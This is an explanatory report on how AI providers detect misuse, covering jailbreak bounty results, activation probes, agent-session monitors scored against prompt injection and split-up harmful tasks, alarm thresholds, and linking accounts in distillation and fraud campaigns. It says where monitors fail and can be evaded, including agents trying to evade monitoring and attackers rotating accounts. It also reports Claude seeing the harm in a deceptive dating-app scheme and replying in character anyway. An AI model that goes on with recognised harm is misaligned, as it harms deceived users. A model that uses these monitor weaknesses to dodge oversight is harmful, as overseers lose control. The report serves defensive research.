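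Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions. The bounty programme had not produced one for the first cascade either, but experts outside the programme defeated that cascade with universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort. The failure of paid volunteers to find such an attack is therefore a poor guide to what a determined team could do. Automated testing has since widened the gap between the two. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) that in November 2026 Anthropic's automated red-teaming system found more serious jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 biosecurity test combinations.

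Anthropic ran the final system for a month on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, where the classifiers recorded their decisions without affecting users. They flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's summary describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that were flagged, including any that deserved refusal. The false-positive rate is therefore at most about 0.05%.

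Anthropic compares this rate with the original 2025 system's 0.38%, a drop of 87%. But its later rebuild of that system refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so most of the improvement came before the cascade and the probe were added. The two intermediate versions refused even less than the final one. The final system's clear advantage is that it needs much less computation while still rarely refusing.

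Screening also fails when the classifier isn't running. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could help an attacker as much as a clever prompt, and they recommend testing the whole service end to end. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a larger failure of this kind, in which Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

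### A probe that carries information forward

*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* notes that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use cascades that start with a probe. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that existing probes performed poorly when moved from short inputs to long ones. New designs helped with length, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle long conversations and deliberate attacks.

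Length matters especially for agents, models that use tools such as a command line to work through a task. The full record of an agent's session, called a trace, includes messages, tool calls and tool results, and can be as long as a book. An average over 16 tokens retains almost nothing of what the user said an hour earlier.

In November 2026 the AI company Reflection AI introduced a probe designed for such sessions, the Iris Cyber Probe, which looks for misuse in hacking. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained it on the activations of Reflection's model Beam. It takes 5,120 activations from one layer, compresses them to 64 numbers and uses these to update a running state, a list of 128 numbers that it carries from token to token. This makes it a recurrent model. The particular type, a minGRU, updates its state $u_t$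 as follows:

$$u_t = (1-g_t)\odot u_{t-1} + g_t\odot\tilde u_t, \qquad p_t = \sigma(w^\top u_t + b)$$

The current token determines the proposed new values $\tilde u_t$ and the gate $g_t$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The new value replaces the old where the gate is near 1, but the old value stays almost unchanged where the gate is near 0, so something from early in the session can still affect the score much later. Each update takes the same amount of computation regardless of session length, and the entire probe has only about 350,000 parameters.

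Iris also differs in its training labels. Cunningham and colleagues labelled whole exchanges, but a harmful request may be followed by a good refusal, and a monitor that keeps flagging after the refusal begins will interrupt it. Alfano and colleagues used a language model to divide each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. The model then answered a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk. If it was too uncertain to rule out either verdict, the chunk got no label. This produced more than a million labelled chunks for training, about 234,000 of them harmful.

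To check whether the labels mattered, the researchers trained otherwise identical probes on either chunk labels or one label per trace. They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, counting only thresholds with a false-positive rate below 10%. At one training setting, the chunk-trained probe scored 0.90 at finding harmful requests, while the trace-trained probe scored 0.64. The trace-trained probe was slightly better at deciding whether a trace contained any harm, scoring 0.96 against 0.95. Which labels are better therefore depends on whether the operator wants to interrupt harmful steps or pick sessions for review.

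The main comparison was with Kimi K3, a general-purpose model from Moonshot that was given the text and a written policy. The researchers set each monitor's thresholds so that it flagged at most 5% or 1% of the harmless traces in a validation set (data held back for tuning). They then tested the monitors on new traces.

| | Iris, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting | Iris, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting |
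|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmful traces caught | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Harmless traces flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

At the 5% setting, Iris was much better at finding the harmful parts of a session but only slightly better at detecting that a session contained any. It also flagged more harmless chunks, mostly in traces that were harmful elsewhere. It flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in those traces, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless traces. Many of the false alarms that the researchers checked seemed to be harmful after all, which suggests that some labels were wrong.

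The comparison somewhat favours Iris because the same labelling process produced Iris's training data and the test labels. Iris could learn patterns specific to that process, while Kimi K3 had only a prompt and one attempt per chunk. Iris's advantage largely disappeared on a separate set of isolated requests about hacking. At the 5% setting, Iris caught 78.7% of the harmful requests and Kimi K3 caught 75.5%, but Iris flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, about twice Kimi K3's 2.9%.

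Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam. Iris reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. Of 88 types of harmful behavior, 16 still had at least one successful attack that went unflagged, down from 77. The attacker had received no feedback from Iris, so these figures are weak evidence of how well Iris would work against someone who probes it and adapts.

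Running Iris reduced Beam's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users when the probe had its own graphics processor, in addition to the four that run Beam. If hardware is scarce, output per processor is the better comparison, and adding the fifth processor lowers it by about 20%. When the probe shared the original four, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Part of that wait occurs because the system takes the sensible precaution of releasing each token to the user only after its score arrives.

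### Why 5% and 0.05% are not comparable

The false-alarm rates for Constitutional Classifiers++ and Iris are not directly comparable. Anthropic's 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers++ is a share of single queries, while Reflection's 5% for Iris is a share of whole traces, which have a median length of around 19,000 tokens. A trace counts as flagged if any labelled part of it crosses the threshold. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.05% of exchanges and its errors are independent, it will flag about 1% of harmless 20-exchange sessions, 20 times the rate per exchange, with no loss of accuracy.

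The traffic differs as well. Anthropic measured its figure on everything that people asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of which presumably had nothing to do with weapons. Reflection deliberately used difficult harmless traces, and legitimate security work can look very much like an attack. The effect is visible in Iris's own results. At the same threshold, it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, 6.9% of harmless traces from deployment data and about 19% of harmless traces from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. (The last figure is very uncertain.)

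Reflection chose 5% as a limit and then measured how much harm Iris caught within it, whereas Anthropic's 0.05% is a measured result that includes correct flags. A fair comparison would require both systems to screen the same sessions for the same kind of harm, which would be hard to arrange because each probe works only with its own model's activations.

### Asking the model for its own assessment

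Anthropic also reuses the guarded model's calculations for self-assessment. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes following each of Claude's replies with a short instruction to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation and needs to write only a few more tokens.

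With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so a conversation that both misjudged in the same way would count as a success. Because misuse is rare, a 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for automatic blocking. Reviewers can use the urgency scores to decide which flagged conversations to read first, but by then the user already has the reply.

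## Judging when a long agent session turns harmful

An agent can do lasting damage in the middle of a session, so its operator needs to know when to stop it. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) points out that a verdict on the completed session comes too late to stop an email or recall stolen data. But stopping too early ruins legitimate work. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles personal data while preparing an authorised report. A monitor that flagged the data in the first two steps would block the report.

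A monitor can catch most harmful sessions and still flag them at the wrong time. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on sessions in which a coding agent begins its assigned task and then does something unauthorised, such as copying out passwords. A monitor with 847 pattern-matching rules flagged 86% of the harmful sessions, but only 23% of those flags came at the first unauthorised step or within the next three, compared with 24% for random timing. On average, the flag came five steps before the first unauthorised step. The monitor also flagged 78% of harmless sessions. A language model that checked each step in context flagged 95% of harmful sessions, with 89% of those flags in that window, and 5.6% of harmless sessions.

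### The harm window

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) scores timing for two kinds of misuse. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful task into requests that look innocent separately. Here the requests all come in one session, since spreading them over several conversations is a different problem. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants an instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows it as if the user had given it. The agent carries out the harm in both cases, so the researchers look in the agent's messages for where the harm starts.

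They describe a monitor by its view, its cadence and its scoring function. The view is the part of the session it reads, and the cadence $C$ is the set of messages at which it gives a score. The scoring function produces the score itself, $\sigma_t$, which runs from 1 to 10 for message $t$. With a threshold of $\theta$, the first flag comes at

$$t^*(\theta) = \min\{t \in C : \sigma_t \ge \theta\}$$

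or never, written $t^* = \infty$, if no score reaches the threshold.

Each harmful session has a harm window, $W = [E, O_{\text{exec}}]$. It opens at $E$, the first message in which the agent commits to a harmful action. It closes at $O_{\text{exec}}$, the first tool call once the agent has committed to the attacker's overall goal, which is normally the call that achieves it. The monitor should place its first flag inside the window as often as possible without flagging too many harmless sessions:

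$$\max_{M,\theta}\; P\big(t^*(\theta)\in W \mid y=1\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad P\big(t^*(\theta)<\infty \mid y=0\big)\le\alpha$$

Here $M$ is the monitor, and $y$ is 1 for a harmful session and 0 for a harmless one. The researchers set $\alpha$, the limit on false positives, at 10%.

Their main example is a phishing attack on an invented company. The session has 72 messages, numbered from 0.

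| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here is |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Drafts an email asking employees for their passwords | Early |
| 25 | Commits to sending it | In the window |
| 32 | Sends it | In the window |
| 41–44 | Collects the replies in a file | In the window |
| 51 | Logs in to the company's portal as an employee | In the window |
| 67 | Announces that it will email financial data to the attacker | In the window |
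| 68 | Sends the data | In the window (last chance) |
| 71 | Reports that it has finished | Late |

The draft at message 14 falls outside the window because the labelling rules treat an unsent draft as harmless.

A flag at message 67 scores the same as one at message 25, although by message 67 the agent has tricked employees, collected their passwords and broken into the portal. A monitor could therefore get a perfect timing score and still allow a serious breach. Someone choosing a monitor should also check how far into the window its flags usually come. This matters more for decomposition, where the median window is ten messages, than for injection, where it is two.

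### Rating actions instead of content

The benchmark contains about 6,200 sessions. The decomposition sessions include 582 harmful ones, 583 harmless ones, 582 harder versions with unrelated requests mixed in, and 1,644 copies in which the agent refuses partway through. The other 2,828 sessions involve injection. In 947 of those, the agent ignores the planted instruction and finishes the user's task, so they count as harmless.

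Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations, of which four show the main pattern:

- The single-message monitor reads only the agent's latest message and rates the action in it.
- The intent monitor reads the whole session so far and rates the overall intent of the tasks.
- The action monitor reads the same history but rates only the agent's latest action.
- The quotation monitor picks out suspicious passages from the session and then rates those passages.

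To compare the monitors, the researchers used the highest score each monitor gave a session to calculate its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting a tie as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table gives results with Google's Gemma 4 26B as the monitoring model. Recall and timing are the best each monitor achieved while flagging at most 10% of harmless sessions.

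| Monitor | Decomposition: AUC | Recall | First flag in window | Injection: AUC | Recall | First flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | 0.90 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.92 | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Intent | 0.96 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.52 | none possible | none possible |
| Action | 0.95 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Quotation | 0.95 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90.0% |

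The intent monitor fails on injection because every injection session contains the planted instruction, including sessions in which the agent ignores it. The monitor gave 63% of the harmless sessions the maximum score of 10, so no threshold could keep false positives to 10%. Rating the agent's latest action instead raised the AUC on injection from 0.52 to 0.99 and lowered the AUC on decomposition by only 0.008. With Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B as the monitoring model, the same change raised the injection AUC from 0.69 to 0.99.

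Ready-made safety classifiers had a milder version of the problem. Llama Guard 4 had an AUC of 0.91 on the main decomposition sessions and 0.80 on injection. Its categories describe harmful content, and none covers an agent that follows an instruction its user never gave. Replacing those categories with the benchmark's own list of rules made no difference on injection.

Asking monitors to reason step by step before scoring helped less than changing what they rate. When Pramod and colleagues tried this with some monitors, Qwen3.6 wrote 38 to 113 times as much text and its AUC on decomposition fell slightly. Gemma's AUC rose by at most 0.036. A larger monitoring model helped on injection. In one family of Qwen models, the action monitor's share of well-timed flags rose from 26% with the 2-billion-parameter version to 94% with the 27-billion-parameter version.

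All these results use a 10% limit on the false-positive rate, which is too high for real traffic because misuse is rare. A lower limit is difficult because the scores are coarse. At a 2% limit, Gemma had no usable threshold for five of the six combinations of monitor (single-message, intent or action) and attack type.

### Why so many flags come early

On decomposition, even the best monitor raised its first flag within the window in only half of the harmful sessions, and nearly all the mistimed flags were early. Lowering the threshold catches more sessions, but it also makes the monitor flag each one earlier.

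The timing figures in the table are also optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold after seeing which gave the best timing. They then set the threshold in advance using a random tenth of the harmless sessions, and repeated this 500 times. The average share of well-timed flags on decomposition fell to 35.9% for the quotation monitor, 26.0% for the action monitor and 3.5% for the intent monitor. The single-message monitor stayed at 32.7%, ahead of the action monitor. Recall hardly changed, and neither did timing on injection.

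The intent monitor's timing was poor partly because it scored user messages as well as the agent's, and it often flagged a harmful request one message before the agent agreed to it. When the researchers counted only the scores on the agent's messages, the monitor's best timing result rose from 16.6% to 41.0%.

Many of the other early flags were reasonable. The researchers examined 21 and found that 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for someone's credentials. Two were on steps that were already harmful but that the labels had not yet marked as harmful, and only one was on harmless content. Many providers would want a flag at message 14 of the phishing example, but such a flag gets no credit for timing here. The low timing scores therefore exaggerate how badly the monitors did.

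Gu and colleagues suggest a milder response to preparation. Their monitor can ask a question, stop the agent or let it continue. In training, the monitor gets the highest reward for asking when a risk has become visible but the agent has not yet broken a rule, and for stopping the agent at the last step where harm is still preventable. Asking would help an honest user whose agent has misunderstood a task, but a phisher can lie in reply.

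### Flags on requests the agent refuses

Pramod and colleagues tested whether monitors respond to what the agent does or to how harmful the conversation sounds. They copied harmful decomposition sessions up to the agent's first harmful commitment and replaced that commitment with a refusal, so the agent in these copies never does anything that the labels count as harmful.

With most monitoring models, monitors that rate actions still flagged 28–48% of the copies, at thresholds meant to flag no more than 10% of harmless sessions. These flags came on the preparatory steps before the refusal. The intent monitor flagged 82–99% of the copies with nine of the ten models tested, and Gemma gave the refusals an average score of 9.3 out of 10. A refusal usually names the suspected fraud or break-in, which is further evidence of what the user wanted.

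Monitors that read a model's activations can have the same problem. *Agent Safety From Within* describes a session in which a patient asks an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant. The monitor's score passed the threshold when the patient made the request, before the agent had acted, and similar requests appear in sessions that end in a refusal.

Whether such a flag is a mistake depends on the monitor's purpose. If the monitor is meant to stop the agent, the flag is unnecessary because the agent was about to stop anyway. But the user still asked for help with something harmful, and an investigator may want to know whether that person tries again with different wording. A provider could record these flags against the account without interrupting the session or taking time from reviewers who handle urgent cases.

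### How realistic the benchmark is

No tool in the benchmark actually runs. Gemma 4 wrote the agent's messages and simulated nearly all the results of its tool calls, except in the opening parts of the injection sessions, which came from recorded runs of other models. In the decomposition sessions, Gemma also knew the attacker's goal while writing, so it could have left clues that a real session would lack. To test for this, the researchers regenerated 50 sessions without showing Gemma the goal. The intent monitor's AUC after eight messages fell only from 0.885 to 0.881, which suggests that such clues weren't helping it much. The simulated agent's 25 tools also include one called "create_virus". Few real agents would have such a tool, and a call to it would be an unusually easy sign of harm to spot.

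The harmless decomposition sessions are ordinary multi-step tasks. Authorised security testing would probably produce more false alarms, as it did for the Iris probe.

Models also made the timing labels for decomposition, with Claude Opus 5 choosing the message where each harm window opens. When a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled 40 of the same sessions, it chose the same message in 27. Most disagreements were over whether an action was harmful at all. Small differences matter because a flag one message before the window gets no credit. Opening the window four messages earlier raised the share of well-timed flags by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors compared. Claude also found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 supposedly harmful sessions. The researchers left these out of the recall and timing figures but kept them in the AUC. The injection labels are more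 reliable because a fixed rule places them at the agent's first message after it reads the planted instruction, or occasionally at its next step.

In the main results, the attackers do not adapt to the monitor. A small additional experiment took 40 sessions of each attack type that a monitor had caught and gave Gemma up to five attempts to disguise each one, with feedback after each failure. Gemma succeeded in at most five of the 40. Against the action monitor, at thresholds set for 10% false positives, it succeeded in none of the injection sessions and one of the decomposition sessions. But Gemma could change only the wording around the agent's actions, which are what the action monitor rates. Pramod and colleagues contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 attacks in which the agent itself tries to evade monitoring. A monitor built on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of them in all ten trials,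 at a 1% false-positive rate. A person who can keep changing an agent's instructions might have a success rate anywhere between these results.

### Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed limit

A provider has to choose its alarm threshold before it sees the sessions it will monitor. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) shows how to choose one using a statistical limit on false alarms. The monitor receives a safety score after each step and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold $\lambda$, which is set to limit the chance of any alarm during a safe session. This is stricter than limiting the chance of a false alarm at each check, because false alarms add up over a long session.

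The operator first collects $n$ sessions known to be safe. For each possible threshold, it calculates $\hat R(\lambda)$, the share of those sessions that would have set off an alarm. It then chooses the highest $\lambda$ that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the limit. With 199 safe sessions and a 5% limit, at most nine may set off an alarm, since $(9+1)/200 = 5\%$. The added $1/(n+1)$ allows for the small size of the sample.

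This method, conformal risk control, keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over the samples that the operator might have drawn. An unlucky sample can still produce a threshold whose false-alarm rate exceeds the limit. A stricter method keeps the rate within the limit with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%, but usually needs more data and catches less. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% limit with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent harmless cases. With 58, the sample has a 5.1% chance ($0.95^{58}$) of containing none of the most suspicious-looking 5% of harmless traffic, so even a threshold that flags nothing in the sample might be too sensitive.

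Both guarantees assume that future sessions resemble the sample. Gao tested this with agents exposed to prompt injection, counting a task as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any safe attempt among ten tries. Thresholds meant to give at most 10% false alarms gave 18.7–20.0% on new tasks. For the monitor at 18.7%, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time if the new tasks were like the old ones. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) found that fixed thresholds broke their limits more as traffic moved away from the original data, and that recalibrating them helped. An operator should therefore repeat the calibration when its users, tools or model change.

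An operator also can't infer from a false-alarm guarantee how much harm the monitor will catch, because a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it. A good AUC isn't enough either. One of Gao's monitors had an AUC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 harmful cases at the threshold set for 5% false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues can limit missed detections instead, but this leads to more false alarms. That guarantee would be fragile against misuse, because it assumes that future attacks resemble those in the sample, and attackers have good reason to change them.

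The simple threshold raised alarms sooner than the more complicated *E-valuator* (2025), which estimates at each step whether the history of scores looks more like a failed session than a successful one. On mathematics problems, the simple threshold caught wrong solutions about halfway through, while *E-valuator* caught more of them but much later. The simple threshold was also faster on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, but no monitor caught more than 80% of the harmful ones.

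These delays run from the start of the session, so an alarm at the first step has the shortest possible delay even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The averages include only the sessions each monitor caught, so a monitor that catches difficult cases late can look slower than one that misses them. Schirmer and colleagues did not test agents. In Pramod and colleagues' decomposition sessions, thresholds fixed in advance usually triggered alarms before the harm window opened, so a shorter delay could make the timing worse.

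## Linking activity across conversations and accounts

A monitor that reads a whole session can still fail to detect misuse spread across several sessions or accounts. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 after asking ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The last question is alarming only when read with the others, since anyone visiting Arizona might ask it.

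Sometimes the information needed to recognize misuse isn't in any conversation. The dating-app studio that Anthropic described in September 2026 ran more than 20 apps and advertised the people on them as human. In two weeks, Claude handled about 2.36 million messages for the studio's 4,700 personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people. That is at most about 94 messages per person. Roughly a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media to make the apps seem authentic. Users had a quota of messages and matches and bought more with in-app coins.

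No single exchange showed that the user believed the character was human or that the user was paying to continue. In a few sampled exchanges, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still replied in character.

Linking the accounts would reveal one operator with thousands of personas, which an honest companion app might also have. The software provided stronger evidence, because one component changed the apps' interface while Apple or Google was reviewing them and another tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. The studio had also used Claude to build the apps, so a provider that connected the studio's programming work with its chat traffic would be much more likely to recognise the scheme. That provider would still see only part of the operation, because the studio used other companies' models to suggest replies to the paid workers and to make profile pictures. Anthropic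 passed its findings to those companies.

### Comparing a query with earlier ones

Security researchers worked on this problem before chatbots became common. An attacker can copy an image classifier by sending it many pictures and training a new model on its answers. An attacker can also fool the classifier by sending hundreds of slightly altered versions of one picture until it mislabels one. No single picture looks suspicious in either case, so researchers built detectors that examine the sequence of pictures.

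Brown and colleagues trace the history of detectors that compare queries with one another. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues introduced in 2018, flags a series of queries if the distances between them differ from those in harmless traffic. In 2020 Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed comparing each new picture with a sliding window of earlier ones, which exposes a run of near-copies. A later system, Blacklight, made the comparison faster with locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to give similar inputs the same code, unlike the fingerprints in an ordinary log. Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that attackers who adapted to such detectors could still evade them.

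A monitor that remembers earlier activity when it judges the present case is called stateful. For a chatbot, it might work as follows:

1. A classifier scores each query as it arrives.
2. The provider stores the most suspicious queries under the user's account.
3. When the user sends another query, a language model reads it together with the stored ones and decides whether they add up to something harmful.

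The language model is necessary because the parts of a divided task may not resemble each other. A request for an invoice and a request for an affectionate message can be part of the same fraud but have little else in common, so measuring the distance between them would not help link them.

### How well stateful monitors did in a test

To test such monitors, Brown and colleagues needed questions that a well-guarded model would refuse and an unguarded but weaker model could not answer. Otherwise an attacker would have no reason to divide up the task. They started with WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, and had GPT-4.1 rewrite the questions to be more dangerous. They kept a question only if three strong models agreed on the answer, Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused it, and two weaker models usually got it wrong. Of 4,800 candidates, 4,042 passed the first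 filter, 1,227 passed the second and 50 biology questions remained at the end, along with some on cybersecurity. (An appendix describes three rounds with 7,500 candidates in total.)

The researchers then had a model split questions into innocent-looking parts. The monitors had to distinguish parts of the refused questions from parts of the original WMDP questions, which leading models almost never refuse. Scoring one prompt at a time, Meta's Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Training it on a fifth of the examples raised this to 0.76. The divided tasks were harder to spot than ordinary jailbreak prompts, on which the same training raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.89.

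Researchers tried two ways of judging a user's history. The first used a rolling window of the user's most recent queries, numbering fewer than 100. This worked when about half of an attacker's queries were harmful, but the attacker could push those out of the window by sending harmless ones. The second used a buffer of the 30 queries with the highest suspicion scores, however old they were. The researchers tested the buffer on simulated users with 10 to 400 queries each.

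| Model making the judgement | AUC on single prompts | AUC on users, with the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on examples | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model benefited much more from the history. The smaller one improved by 0.03, which is disappointing given that its input included up to 30 prompts instead of one.

The classifier's ranking errors may explain why the buffer doesn't help more. Suppose an attacker hides 20 harmful queries among 380 harmless ones. A window of the last 50 queries would contain 2.5 harmful ones on average. A buffer of the 30 most suspicious queries could hold all 20, but only if the classifier ranked them near the top. With an AUC of 0.76, a harmful query would score below about 91 of the harmless ones on average, so many of the 20 would never enter the buffer. The buffer can also make a harmless heavy user look suspicious,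 because the 30 most suspicious of 400 queries will usually look worse than the 30 most suspicious of 40.

Brown and colleagues report AUCs and precision–recall curves rather than a false-positive rate at one chosen threshold, but they say that mixing in harmless queries significantly increased false positives for every classifier they tried. As a rough illustration of an AUC of 0.86, assume that the scores of harmful and harmless users follow bell curves of equal width. A monitor that flagged 1% of harmless users would then catch about 21% of harmful ones. Among a million users, 100 of them harmful, it would correctly flag about 21 and wrongly flag about 10,000.

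Real traffic might be easier to monitor, since the harmless examples in this test came from subjects like hazardous biology, which most people never ask about. It might also be harder, because the monitor was trained on examples from the same attacks it was tested on. The simulated users were also made of randomly drawn prompts, so they lacked the continuity of a real person's work.

The test also assumed that the provider could trace each query to the user who sent it. An attacker who switches accounts starts with an empty buffer each time. Brown and colleagues reply that new accounts cost money and take effort to set up, and that creating and rotating them may leave detectable traces. To use those traces, the provider has to work out which accounts belong to the same attacker.

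### Working out which accounts belong together

An investigator usually starts with one account that is known to be bad and looks for others that share its logged details, such as a payment card, a network address, a system prompt or the times at which it is active. How much a match means depends on how many unrelated accounts would match too. Suppose a provider has a million accounts and has identified one of the forty in the invented fraud ring. With made-up but plausible numbers, the search for the other 39 might go like this:

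| Accounts that match on | In the ring | Unrelated | Share in the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 39 | 999,960 | 0.004% |
| Network address, belonging to a VPN | 30 | 1,000 | 3% |
| Address and opening date | 24 | 10 | 71% |
| Address, opening date and system prompt | 22 | Probably none | Nearly 100% |

A VPN sends many customers' traffic through the same address, so matching accounts by address alone would wrongly flag about 33 accounts for each correct one. Requiring two more details to match removes nearly all the mistakes but cuts the number of ring accounts found from 30 to 22. An investigator can recover some of the missing ones by repeating the search from each newly found account. This is a simple form of clustering, in which a single wrong match can join two unrelated groups, so that every account in one seems connected to every account in the other.

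The calculation also assumes that unrelated accounts match on each detail independently, which is not true of resellers' accounts. Resellers buy or create accounts in bulk and sell access to people who cannot or do not want to register themselves, so the accounts share addresses, opening dates and payment methods even when the customers are unconnected. A cluster of matching accounts may therefore identify the reseller but not the customer who misused the model.

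Anthropic met this problem with an account that had drafted a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The account's email address was randomly generated and created shortly before use, and its logins came through proxies (computers that relay traffic and hide its origin) that a banned group of fake accounts had also used. The account turned out to be a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer had spent about an hour on the grant application. A stateful monitor would have put all the customers' queries in the same buffer.

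### The distillation campaigns

The largest published cases of account linking involve distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic objects to rivals covertly distilling Claude through fake accounts, against its terms. PRADA was meant to detect the same kind of model theft on a far smaller scale.

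Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The individual prompts could look harmless. One typical example asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. Variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all directed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic used other clues to work out who was responsible:

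- DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Details attached to the requests led to particular researchers.
- Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made the connection harder to notice. Request details matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- MiniMax's activity fitted its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

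Other companies had observed some of the same activity on their own platforms, and Anthropic used their evidence as well.

The developers generally reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which resell access in places where Anthropic does not offer it, including China. Anthropic calls these services' networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each banned one. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

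The campaigns grew. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in a letter seen by Reuters, accused Alibaba of more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In September Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million. The periods overlap, so the figures should not be added. If both are right, more than 120 million exchanges came after 5 June, unless Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. In September Anthropic also attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot from May to July and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

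Spread over so many accounts, even these volumes can look ordinary. The averages below come from dividing Anthropic's figures, and assume that every account was active throughout:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, forwarding customers' requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
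| Zhipu, one June operation | 771,000 | 273 | 10 | 282 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 857 |

A programmer using a coding assistant could easily send 26 messages in a day. A limit on messages per account might have caught Alibaba at its peak, but it would have missed Moonshot and Xiaomi unless it were so low that it blocked many ordinary customers.

Alibaba's requests came from many accounts, but each contained the same fixed prompt, which made Claude write out its reasoning before its answer. Alibaba turned the results into training data for its Qwen models. Its first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. When Anthropic banned this pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek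 and Xiaomi, so even a well-defined cluster of accounts could include traffic from several companies.

Banning thousands of accounts therefore interrupted the campaign only briefly. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious proxy accounts to the organisation behind them and act against everything connected with it, instead of banning accounts one at a time. This should at least prevent a customer from moving to a spare pool of accounts that Anthropic has already linked to the first, though the customer can still start again with new ones. In May, Anthropic banned the accounts behind the covert platform for virologists and worked with partners to take down its relays. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was using consumer subscriptions registered under new identities.

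Anthropic has also tried to make the stolen material less valuable. Claude now gives a summary of its internal reasoning, which is less useful for training another model than the full text.

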